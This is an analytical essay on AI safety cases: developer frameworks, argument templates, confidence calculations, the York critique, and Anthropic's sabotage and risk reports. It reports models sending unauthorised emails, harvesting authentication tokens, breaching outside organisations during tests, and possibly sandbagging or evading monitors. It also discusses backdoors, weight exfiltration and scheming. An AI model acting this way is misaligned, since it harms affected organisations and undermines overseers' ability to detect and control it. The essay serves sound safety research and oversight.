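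xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft ready for Paris. The draft applied to future models that it was not yet developing, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May, and the Future of Life Institute dates the finished framework to 20 August 2025.

The finished version of xAI's framework was unusual in setting numerical conditions for deployment. For example, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests in a test and lied less than half the time on an honesty benchmark. Anyone with the tests can check these conditions, which is not true of Google's "acceptable level". But xAI did not explain why a model that lies 49% of the time on that benchmark is safe to release, which a safety case would require.

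Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation.

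## Safety case sketches published since 2024

While developers were writing safety cases into their policies, researchers were working out what such a case would contain. Since 2024 they have published a series of sketches that set out an argument for safety, usually for a hypothetical model, and leave the developer to supply the evidence. Anyone can read and criticize these sketches, unlike the cases OpenAI and Google keep private, and the researchers usually list the weak points themselves.

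### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four families and illustrates them with the example of how someone might show that a robber will not steal a diamond.

| Family | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer claims about the AI system | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | It could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions | Testers may overlook a strategy or fail to draw out an ability |
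| Control | The robber is in jail | It could not cause a catastrophe given the restrictions around it | Testers have to find the best ways around the restrictions before anyone else does |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | It could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use, and rare inputs may set off failures that testers never saw |
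| Deference | The head of the security service says the diamond is secure | A credible AI adviser judges it to be safe | The adviser needs a trustworthiness argument of its own |

A safeguards argument against misuse, such as the one Anthropic made for Claude Opus 4, is a control argument. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down the table as their systems became more powerful, starting with inability arguments and perhaps ending with deference arguments.

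They also rated example arguments by how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None of the sixteen got full marks on all three. Inability arguments from capability tests did well on the first two but badly on the third. A system that could do half the cognitive work in a large economy would probably need some of the abilities that the tests look for, such as making enough money online to keep itself running. Developers would therefore lose the inability argument at about the point where their systems become most valuable.

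### The cyber template, from top to bottom

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote an inability argument about cyberattacks for a hypothetical model in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They chose cyberattacks because researchers understand comparatively well how these cause harm, and inability because it is the simplest kind of argument to make.

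The template is a tree of claims. Each step splits a broad claim into narrower ones, or replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test, until the claims are specific enough for evidence to support them directly. Each step needs an assumption to be valid, for example that the narrower claims together cover everything in the broad one. Goemans and colleagues attached eight "defeaters" to the tree, which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it.

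The template's top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. A complete safety case would add similar claims about weapons and loss of control, and would have to show that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. The template does not attempt this, and it puts no number on "unacceptable". Goemans and colleagues said that nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical limit for frontier AI, and that linking test scores to one would suggest more rigour than existed. The gap that simeon_c found in the first frameworks therefore remains, although these researchers explained why they left it.

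The next step divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. A novel attack is one that AI makes possible and that resembles nothing seen before, so testers cannot check for it in advance. The developer instead commits to watching for such attacks, revising the safety case if one appears, and taking the system offline if necessary. Two of the defeaters apply here. Harm may spread faster than the monitoring can detect it, and a company has strong incentives not to shut down its own product. This branch rests on what the developer will do later, so it is not really an inability argument.

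For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. There are seven tiers of attacker, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. The worked example is a "technical non-expert", perhaps a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, who wants to find and exploit a weakness in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the AI system cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional experience. Developers should, at a minimum, test the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reasoned that if the system cannot help with those, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

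The template then uses capture-the-flag exercises to stand in for the real attack. In these exercises, the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters, and a computer can grade the result. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. For each set, the developer specifies the score that corresponds to each tier of attacker.

The developer has to show that success on the exercises is a good predictor of success in a real attack, and that the scores match what people at each tier achieve without the system's help. Ideally, the developer would show this by experiment, although volunteers may lack a criminal's motivation. Commercial pressure might also lead testers to choose tasks that the system does badly on, and a total score can hide what the system can do when it combines several skills.

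The next step is testing, in which the system can attempt the tasks alone, with hints from a supervisor, or as an assistant to a person. In the example, it works under human supervision and scores no higher than apprentice level at finding weaknesses.

A low score is good evidence only if the testers drew out the system's full ability. They may not have tried hard enough, or the system may have deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. To address the first problem, the developer can document its methods, have outsiders review them, and keep up with new techniques. It can also fine-tune the model on examples of successful attacks. Goemans and colleagues thought fine-tuning would also help against sandbagging, because a model could not resist it without a sudden jump in ability. The last three defeaters are that attackers may keep better techniques secret, that a state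 may have better training examples, and that a model might resist fine-tuning after all.

If all this holds, the system cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level, because it performed below that level on tasks that predict real ability, and the testers tried hard to draw out its skills. If the same is true of the other risk models, the system gives no dangerous help with conventional attacks. With monitoring in place for novel attacks, the developer can then conclude that the cyber risk is acceptable.

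The step from the easiest risk models to all the others looks weakest. A system might be useless to a beginner and still save an expert weeks of work, or let a criminal group attack many more targets at once. Goemans and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem and called for more work on the scale and frequency of attacks, and on systems that act without a human attacker. They also assumed, without evidence, that several of their lists were complete. They thought uncertainty about whether an analysis had covered everything was perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

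### How doubts add up

Goemans and colleagues treated each claim as simply true or false and suggested that later work should attach probabilities. Probabilities matter because confidence in a whole case can be much lower than confidence in each of its claims. For example, a hypothetical developer's case might require six claims to be true: the developer has listed the right threats, chosen representative tasks, set the scores correctly, drawn out the model's abilities, ruled out sandbagging, and built monitoring that works. If reviewers are 95% confident in each claim and the claims are independent, their confidence in the whole case is 0.95^6, or about 74%. To reach 95% for the whole case, they would need about 99.1% confidence in each claim.

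Real claims share causes, so they are not independent. If one team chose the tasks, set the scores and ran the tests under the same deadline, rushing could spoil all three. A model that hides its abilities would make several kinds of evidence unreliable.

When failures tend to happen together, the chance that all six claims hold is higher than 74%. It can be anywhere from 70% to 95%, depending on how much the failures overlap. But overlap makes a safeguard less useful as a backup for another. Two safeguards that each miss 5% of attacks will together miss only 0.25% if their failures are independent, but 5% if the same attacks defeat both.

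Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate the confidence in part of the cyber template using Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. They expanded the branch on novel attacks into a claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down.

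This fragment depended on seven probabilities, three for the evidence and four for the assumptions that linked the evidence to the claims. Barrett and colleagues chose illustrative values, including 60% confidence that the developer would detect every novel attack within a day. Multiplying the seven values gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. A more cautious method, which subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%, gave a negative number that they rounded up to zero. Each of the seven values would have to be about 99.3% for the fragment to reach 95% by either method, and the fragment is only a small part of a full case.

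They thought that level would be very hard to reach, because some of the claims are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system when the protocol required it. Another difficulty is that some doubts remain after the developer has done what it can. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer has to assess the risk from any doubt it decides to accept. But nobody can properly assess the risk that monitoring may miss novel attacks, because nobody knows what those attacks will be.

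Any such calculation also needs a source for its probabilities. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, act as experts from different fields and revise their estimates over several rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were more accurate than the site's own. The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, and the one for models scheming to get around fine-tuning was 19%.

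These estimates apply to the template as published, before any developer has tried to fix its problems. They varied little between runs, so another reviewer could reproduce them. But fifty copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A good record on general news questions also establishes little about cyber defence.

Every extra claim also lowers the total unless someone is completely sure of it, so a more thorough argument can score worse. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advised using the numbers to compare versions of an argument rather than as an absolute measure of confidence. Barrett and colleagues agreed, and cited a separate study in which 13 of 19 safety practitioners viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. They concluded that a detailed shared understanding between developers and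 regulators might be the most realistic goal.

Developers should still say how much harm they would accept, because they can set a limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe even if they cannot say exactly how sure they are of staying within it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish confidence in an argument from a probability inside the claim, as when a forecaster predicts sun and is separately known to be right 19 times out of 20. simeon_c had asked for a probability inside the claim.

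### How inability arguments expire

Even a sound inability argument holds only for a limited time, because people keep finding better prompts and tools for a model after testing ends. Clymer and colleagues suggested that developers show a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task, since a model that fails even those is clearly far from being able to do the task itself. Developers can also watch for better prompts and tools and withdraw the model if necessary, but withdrawal works only if they have kept its weights secure.

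A new model can invalidate a safety case's argument. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a practice network, or "range", where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version did so in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two versions could be due to chance, but chance is much less likely to explain the improvement over Opus 4.6.

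A developer might still have tried to argue inability for Opus 4.6, with a thin margin. The cyber template's inability argument would be very hard to sustain for Mythos Preview. Carrying out a 32-step attack on a practice network does not show that a model could attack a defended power grid, but a model that can do it by itself can almost certainly raise a technical non-expert above the apprentice level for some attacks. By September, OpenAI had classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so the company could no longer argue inability in that field. The template stopped fitting the strongest models within about a year and a half of its publication. It can still be used for weaker models, and its questions about tasks, scores and elicitation apply to any test of a dangerous ability.

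### Sketches for more capable models

In November 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of parts of a safety case for models at ASL-4, a safety level it had not yet defined. It described them as hypothetical examples rather than official policy or predictions. They addressed the risk that a model might sabotage its users' work. One relied on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, to look for signs of deceptive reasoning. Another analysed training incentives to argue that the model had no reason to develop a goal that would lead to sabotage. Anthropic acknowledged that none of the three fully dealt with the risk.

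Several sketches, including Anthropic's third, are based on the argument that control measures such as restrictions and monitoring would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one.

Apollo Research's sketch, also from November 2024, concerned scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A developer might argue that its system cannot scheme, or that it could not do serious harm by scheming, and might add evidence that the system's goals are reasonably close to what its developers want. According to the sketch, developers could not yet confidently satisfy many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

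Google DeepMind turned the first of Apollo's arguments into a set of tests in its 2025 paper on stealth and situational awareness. Five tests measure whether a model can work out how to get around oversight, and eleven measure whether it can reason about itself and its circumstances. Google DeepMind argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, and it found no worrying level of either ability in the models it tested. This argument may also be ceasing to hold, given Google's doubts about the same abilities in Gemini 4 Argon.

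In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published a sketch of a trustworthiness argument based on debate. It covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debates, in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The safety case rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debating, agents that are good at debating are mostly honest, this agent will stay honest because training continues while it works, and the company can tolerate occasional errors.

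The crucial link is between debating well and honesty, because an agent might learn to win by persuading the judge of something false. The sketch is partly a list of open problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument could be convincing.

### The York critique

Researchers from the older assurance tradition have questioned whether these sketches are really safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York examined what they call "alignment safety cases", the approach taken by Clymer and colleagues, by Buhl and colleagues, and in later work at the UK AI Security Institute. Tim Kelly, also at York, developed some of the ideas that Haddon-Cave drew on.

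The York researchers say that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case", the basic idea of a structured argument, the diagrams, and the justification that safety cases have worked in dangerous industries and should therefore work for AI. They argue that this inference holds only if AI researchers also adopt the techniques that made safety cases useful, and they think most of those techniques were left out.

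The sketches' main omission is safety work throughout a system's life. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. The AI sketches mostly address whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues compared this with aviation, where an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. A developer that trains a model first and then reports that it could not find anything wrong has skipped most of the process, such as considering whether to remove material on weapons from the training data.

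The sketches also omit the systematic hazard and risk assessment that simeon_c found missing from the frameworks in 2023. They mostly start with a few catastrophic dangers that researchers already worry about. Engineers do the assessment before they write the argument, and they record who has accepted the remaining risk. The York researchers warned that without this work, an AI safety case could become the kind of "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave described.

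One criticism of the cyber template is that its evidence directly supports the claim about novel attacks, with no argument explaining why the evidence is sufficient. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning parts of safety cases into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues at York think this conflicts with the purpose of a safety case, which should change with the system and its setting. Clymer and colleagues also proposed that outside experts write a "risk case" against each system, which a regulator could weigh against the safety case as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues objected that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases, and that authorities including the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them.

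Their alternative starts with the risk assessment and builds the argument from it. The top goal is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this goal, the argument covers two hazardous events: the system provides dangerous help with weapons, or it deceives its developers about its goals. For each event, the argument shows how the developer controls the risk during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each stage.

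In a simpler illustration for weapons, the developer recognises that it cannot remove all the dangerous information from its training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In British practice, the test is whether the developer has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

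This alternative is also a sketch. Its evidence comes from the research literature rather than from the record of one model, and it does not estimate how much risk would remain after the weapons safeguards. The York researchers recognise a further difficulty with the usual calculation, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The severity of human extinction seems infinite, so even a tiny probability of it would rule out any deployment. They suggest the "reasonably practicable" principle as a solution. But that principle involves weighing safety against cost, and the company would be weighing its own costs against a risk to everyone.

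### What safety case researchers can answer

The early papers address some of these points, although they were written before the York critique appeared. Goemans and colleagues said that assurance also matters before deployment, and expected safety cases for more capable systems to inform decisions about training. Clymer and colleagues thought their framework could be adapted for the same purpose. After release, Clymer and colleagues wanted auditors to monitor systems continuously and withdraw certification if new evidence undermined the case, while the cyber template from Goemans and colleagues includes procedures for revising the case and shutting the system down. The York critique is therefore strongest on the early stages of a model's life, which the sketches address least.

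Goemans and colleagues also argued for safety cases on grounds that do not depend on their record in other industries. They thought that even an imperfect case makes developers reason more rigorously and shows where people disagree. Barrett and colleagues' work on novel attacks supports this. When they filled in the argument that the York researchers later found missing, they identified the assumption that monitoring would catch a novel attack within a day. They thought the objection to this assumption was quite likely to hold, since attackers have sometimes exploited weaknesses undetected for long periods. Spelling out the argument showed that the evidence was insufficient, which also supports the York researchers' complaint about the template.

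The history that Feakins and colleagues describe does not settle whether a risk case, a document opposing the safety case, would help. Haddon-Cave wanted someone able to attack the assumptions of a safety case, and a risk case would give that person a clear job. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommended that challengers inside the company, and then outside it, search the case for flaws. They cited an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One of the reviewers attributed the finding partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they had not set out to confirm that the system was safe.

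The hardest question is how much of the older method can work for AI. Aircraft engineers can trace a part's behaviour to decisions in its design. Developers of frontier models often discover what a model can do only by testing it, so their safety arguments have to rely more on tests. Goemans and colleagues say that the opacity of these systems makes it difficult to claim that any safety analysis is complete. Feakins and colleagues accept that many numerical methods from engineering may not transfer and that AI still lacks industry standards from which to derive safety requirements. A developer can still keep a record of hazards from the start of a project, assign responsibility for each one and explain why it accepted those that remained.

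### From sketch to released model

It is unclear whether any developer has completed one of these sketches for a model it released. Google DeepMind's researchers ran their stealth tests on real models, but the cyber template describes a hypothetical system, and Barrett and colleagues used invented numbers to study that template.

Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, described Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as the first safety case from a frontier developer on this kind of danger. The work revealed practical constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. Bowman also found the usual separation into arguments from capability, alignment and control (roughly three of Clymer and colleagues' families) inadequate for current models, which could already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring.

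## Anthropic's sabotage and risk reports

Anthropic followed Bowman's pilot with a series of reports on models it was already using. In each, the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the people who run them. The longest, the 186-page Risk Report of August 2026, sets out this argument in eight numbered claims. No developer has published anything closer to a safety case for a real model. However, Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026 and the company learned of it only later, which counts against the reports.

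### Why Anthropic wrote them

The reports grew out of the "affirmative case" on misalignment that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. This threshold made sense as a trigger because a model that does the work of junior researchers can access the code, data and experiments that shape the next model, so it could do damage long before customers used it.

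Anthropic determined that neither Claude Opus 4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so its policy did not require the document for either. But as such determinations became less certain, Anthropic promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This test was easier to apply because a company can usually tell whether a new model outperforms an old one, while nobody could say with confidence whether a model could stand in for a junior researcher.

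The drawback was that these reports were not part of the rule, so the policy would not have required Anthropic to act if one had come out badly.

### The 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the first report on 28 October 2025 as practice for duties the policy might later impose. Anthropic (2025) wrote in the report that it was "not currently load-bearing", because Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. The work took six months and, according to Bowman, required information from hundreds of people. The team described nine representative ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

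They also extended the conclusion to future models within a stated scope. This is convenient for a company that releases a model every few months, but the extension's reliability depends on how well the scope is defined, because a safety case built on tests of one model provides little evidence about a successor with new abilities.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review of the pilot on behalf of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety claims. Hubinger had defended scaling policies in 2023 as a first step, and the pilot was one of the next steps. METR (2025) reviewed the pilot externally. It received drafts with and without the redactions, along with other materials, so it could judge whether the redactions hid anything important.

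METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supports the report's assessment of the overall level of risk but disputes some of its reasoning. The reviewers mainly disagreed about "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which they thought might escape detection. They also made recommendations for later reports. Safety cases need reviewers to challenge weak reasoning even when they accept the conclusion, because that reasoning may be what fails for the next model.

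### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published the public version of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. The report opens its argument with three claims. The first concerns what to expect before any testing: earlier models had not turned out to be dangerous, training gave this one little reason to develop harmful goals, and researchers find it difficult to build coherently or subtly misaligned models even when they try. The second is that Anthropic's alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals and only limited misbehaviour in particular contexts. Anthropic also argued that this assessment had not lost its value through contamination, where test material leaks into training, or through Goodhart's law, where a measure tends to stop being informative once people optimise for it.

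The third claim is that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined the assessment. Anthropic pointed to the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and discussed whether the model could tell that it was being tested. If the third claim is false, a clean result on the second provides little evidence, because a model able to deceive its testers would produce the same result.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had sometimes sent emails without permission in order to complete a task. In internal use, the model had aggressively collected authentication tokens, which give access to a system. In tests where it operated a computer through its screen, it had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anthropic attributed the model's limited misalignment to attempts to finish its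 task by any means, and thought prompting could correct this. The company expected narrowly targeted flaws, such as a backdoor planted by poisoning the training data, to be especially hard to catch. It again rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible.

So the low rating depended partly on how Anthropic interpreted the misbehaviour it had seen. An over-eager model seems less threatening than a scheming one because it does not hide what it does. The breaches that Anthropic discovered that summer showed how much damage an over-eager model could do.

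### The first Risk Report and the April update

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy required Anthropic to publish such a report every three to six months, and to describe what had changed whenever it released a significant new model in between. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, reused the opening claims from the Opus 4.6 report in its chapter on sabotage.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubted that the reports would restrain the company. They did not have to coincide with model releases, no release depended on them, and the policy required external review only in certain circumstances. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped write the pilot, defended that limit, saying external reviews were high-stakes and experimental. Mowshowitz thought this a poor reason because a review could not delay a product anyway. He wrote that if Anthropic only had to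 convince itself with a safety case, it could always do so when the stakes were high enough. He still regarded the reports as one of the few parts of the new policy that mattered.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to need an update. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April and corrected it three days later. The corrections narrowed two claims by clarifying that testers had attacked one key component of Anthropic's monitoring system, not the whole system, and that one passage about future risks covered only failures similar to those already seen in Mythos Preview. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the report publicly, but readers of the original could have come away with too much confidence in the monitoring.

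An essay from Redwood Research challenged a deeper assumption in the update. Anthropic had concluded, though it was only "moderately confident", that Mythos Preview probably "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". The essay calls this a reliability claim, because it holds only if the tests would have revealed such a tendency. It argues that claims of this kind are not strongly supported by tests of a model's abilities or by auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. METR's own risk report on frontier models relied on them too.

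The essay also objects to treating hidden ability and hidden motive as separate questions. Training tends to remove bad goals that show, so such a goal might survive only in a model with strong deceptive abilities. Suppose reviewers put the chance that a model can deceive its overseers at 5% and the chance that it has a coherent bad goal at 2%. The chance of both would be 0.1% if the two were independent, but 2%, twenty times higher, if bad goals survive only in models that can hide them.

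### The August 2026 argument in outline

Anthropic's second full report, the *Risk Report* (2026) published in August, covers the risks of misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment chapter comes closest to a safety case. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release it.

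Anthropic begins by listing eight ways a model could bring about a catastrophe. The model could hold back effort across safety research or deliberately undermine particular projects. It could plant backdoors in code or poison training data to help a later model. It could copy its own weights out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It could also corrupt research at other large AI developers or the decisions of major governments.

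For harm along these routes, Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it knows about from misalignment it has not found. It then separates pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some. The risk from each is roughly the probability of the misalignment multiplied by the harm it would do and the probability that nobody would stop that harm.

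| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Expected harm before countermeasures | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Combined with harm | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

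Claim 1 supports all three rows of the table. Claims 7 and 8 cover two things the table leaves out, routes that Anthropic did not list and misalignment that someone engineered on purpose. The method improves on the February argument because a critic can see which number or word would have to change for the conclusion to change.

### Covert capabilities and known misalignment

Claim 1 is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic means the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it uses to assess and control a model, for instance by planning something harmful without leaving traces. Most of the later claims depend on this one because they rest on Anthropic having looked for a problem and not found it. In February, Anthropic had supported the equivalent claim partly by citing Opus 4.6's unreliability on complex work, but that evidence weakens as models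 get better at such work.

Anthropic conceded that its models' covert abilities might be stronger than it believed, and that the models might recognise tests more often than its measurements show. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* explains why these two possibilities are worse together. A model that knows it is being tested, and can deceive, might do badly on purpose to get itself released or to reduce the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct it to underperform. Anthropic was working on more realistic tests but accepted that its methods for measuring test awareness are imperfect.

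Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic had seen misbehaviour that concerned it, but it thought the models were trying too hard to do well at their assigned tasks, and it had no evidence that they concealed anything. It qualified the claim by noting that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, and that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during tests at the UK AI Security Institute. The second qualification is a large one for a claim about known behaviour, because Anthropic published its rating before reading relevant records.

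### Misalignment that nobody has found

Anthropic rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" (Claim 3), the strongest wording of any of the eight claims. Four lines of evidence support it, each weaker than the whole:

- Earlier Anthropic models, trained in similar ways, had not shown such misalignment, which makes it "unlikely" in the new ones.
- Researchers had deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and the results were not subtle. Anthropic therefore thinks that such a model would be easy to notice, and that ordinary training would not produce one. On this evidence it rates the problem only "somewhat unlikely", and it said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had reduced its confidence.
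- The specific training of these models was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced the problem, because it would have been strange for bad behaviour to appear only after training without any sign during it.
- The alignment assessment had many opportunities to find evidence and found none, which again makes the problem "unlikely".

Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one only if they can fail independently. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate of the chance of hidden misalignment, and each of four lines of evidence would lower it to 20% on its own. If the four are independent, together they lower it to about 0.4%. If a single mistake could defeat all four, it stays at 20%. Anthropic's lines of evidence share a weakness. The record of earlier models and the alignment assessment both rely on Claim 1, that serious misalignment would have been visible. A model good enough at hiding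 its misalignment would defeat both, and would probably look fine during training as well.

Claim 4 covers context-dependent misalignment with similar evidence, which Anthropic considers weaker because behaviour that appears only in rare situations is easier to miss. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes, and that current models are not yet capable of this. This inability argument is one part of a larger case, and it will expire in the same way as the cyber template. Among the limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that context-dependent misalignment could be better hidden and more dangerous than it assumes.

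### Whether Anthropic would stop the harm

Claim 5 is that Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. For reversible harm inside the company, the argument is that a model that wanted to cause harm would probably try more than once, many of the attempts would fall where Anthropic monitors, and Anthropic would notice at least one and act. Even a monitor that catches only 30% of attempts would catch at least one of ten attempts about 97% of the time, if each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. The chances would not be independent if the model found a reliable blind spot.

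The chain helps less with irreversible harm, because a single success may be enough. Anthropic identifies two likely routes to such harm, a model copying out its own weights and a model running unauthorised inside the company, and argues that it would probably stop both in time. It thinks sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and possible to catch, which fits poorly with its admission under Claim 2 that sandbagging is hard to detect. For customers' use of the models, it relies on volume being lower and uses being more cautious than inside the company, and calls mitigation only "somewhat likely".

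Claim 6, on unknown pervasive misalignment, is also only "somewhat likely". Anthropic relies mainly on the problem being absent, and less on its ability to cope with it. If Claim 3 were wrong, the company would depend on a second line of defence in which it has moderate confidence.

### Whether the threat models suffice

Claim 7 is that the eight routes cover enough of the danger. Anthropic supports it by saying that it tried to think of every plausible route and that these were the best candidates, but it could still have missed an important one. Goemans and colleagues had identified this kind of uncertainty as perhaps the central difficulty of AI safety cases, and the August report does not solve it.

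Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic argues that it would be difficult to build a capable backdoor into a model and keep it hidden through the current training process, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe this way because it would hurt them too. Others could test the first reason, since it is technical. The second is a guess about motives, and it is weakest when applied to a state, which might want secret control over a rival's models without wanting a catastrophe.

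### Redactions and a review by the model itself

Anthropic redacted parts of the August report and included a section explaining the scope of the redactions. The Opus 4.6 report had five redacted passages, and the pilot had some too. Readers can see that text is missing but must rely on others to judge whether it matters.

Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents, asked it how honest the report was, and published the answer. According to the Russian news item *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the model found the report mostly candid but raised three problems: one section was more reassuring than the full record justified, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. The company called the criticism fair.

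A model can hardly be an independent reviewer of the argument that it is safe, and its praise is weak evidence, because a deceptive model would praise the report too. Its complaints are more useful because they are specific and someone with the same documents could check them. The last complaint describes a serious fault in a safety case. Readers of the public version cannot weigh the most informative piece of evidence, and they know it is missing only because Anthropic printed the complaint.

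### The breaches during misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026, two weeks before the report came out, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations while taking cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth case from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

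The same outside partner built all four tests. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. As is standard in these tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions.

Anthropic found the first three cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude read those and found the same four incidents and no others that were similar or worse.

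Members of Congress had already questioned Anthropic. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar listed questions the company had not fully answered, including whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, whether anyone had warned it beforehand, and how close one of its models had come to obtaining funds. The January case showed that there had been at least one other incident.

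Anthropic had told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei accepted in his reply to Calvin that the company could have handled it better. The original reading has some merit. A model that attacks a target because its testers said the target was fake has not disobeyed anyone, and human error exposed real organisations.

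Even so, the incidents weaken the reassurance in Claim 2, since a model that was only trying hard at its task harmed real organisations. They also weaken the chain of detection in Claim 5, because Anthropic discovered the breaches by searching old records, seven months late in the January case, rather than through a monitor's alarm at the time. None of the eight routes in the August report describes a model breaking into an outside company during a test, although Anthropic could fairly reply that it had listed routes to catastrophe and that these breaches fell far short of one.

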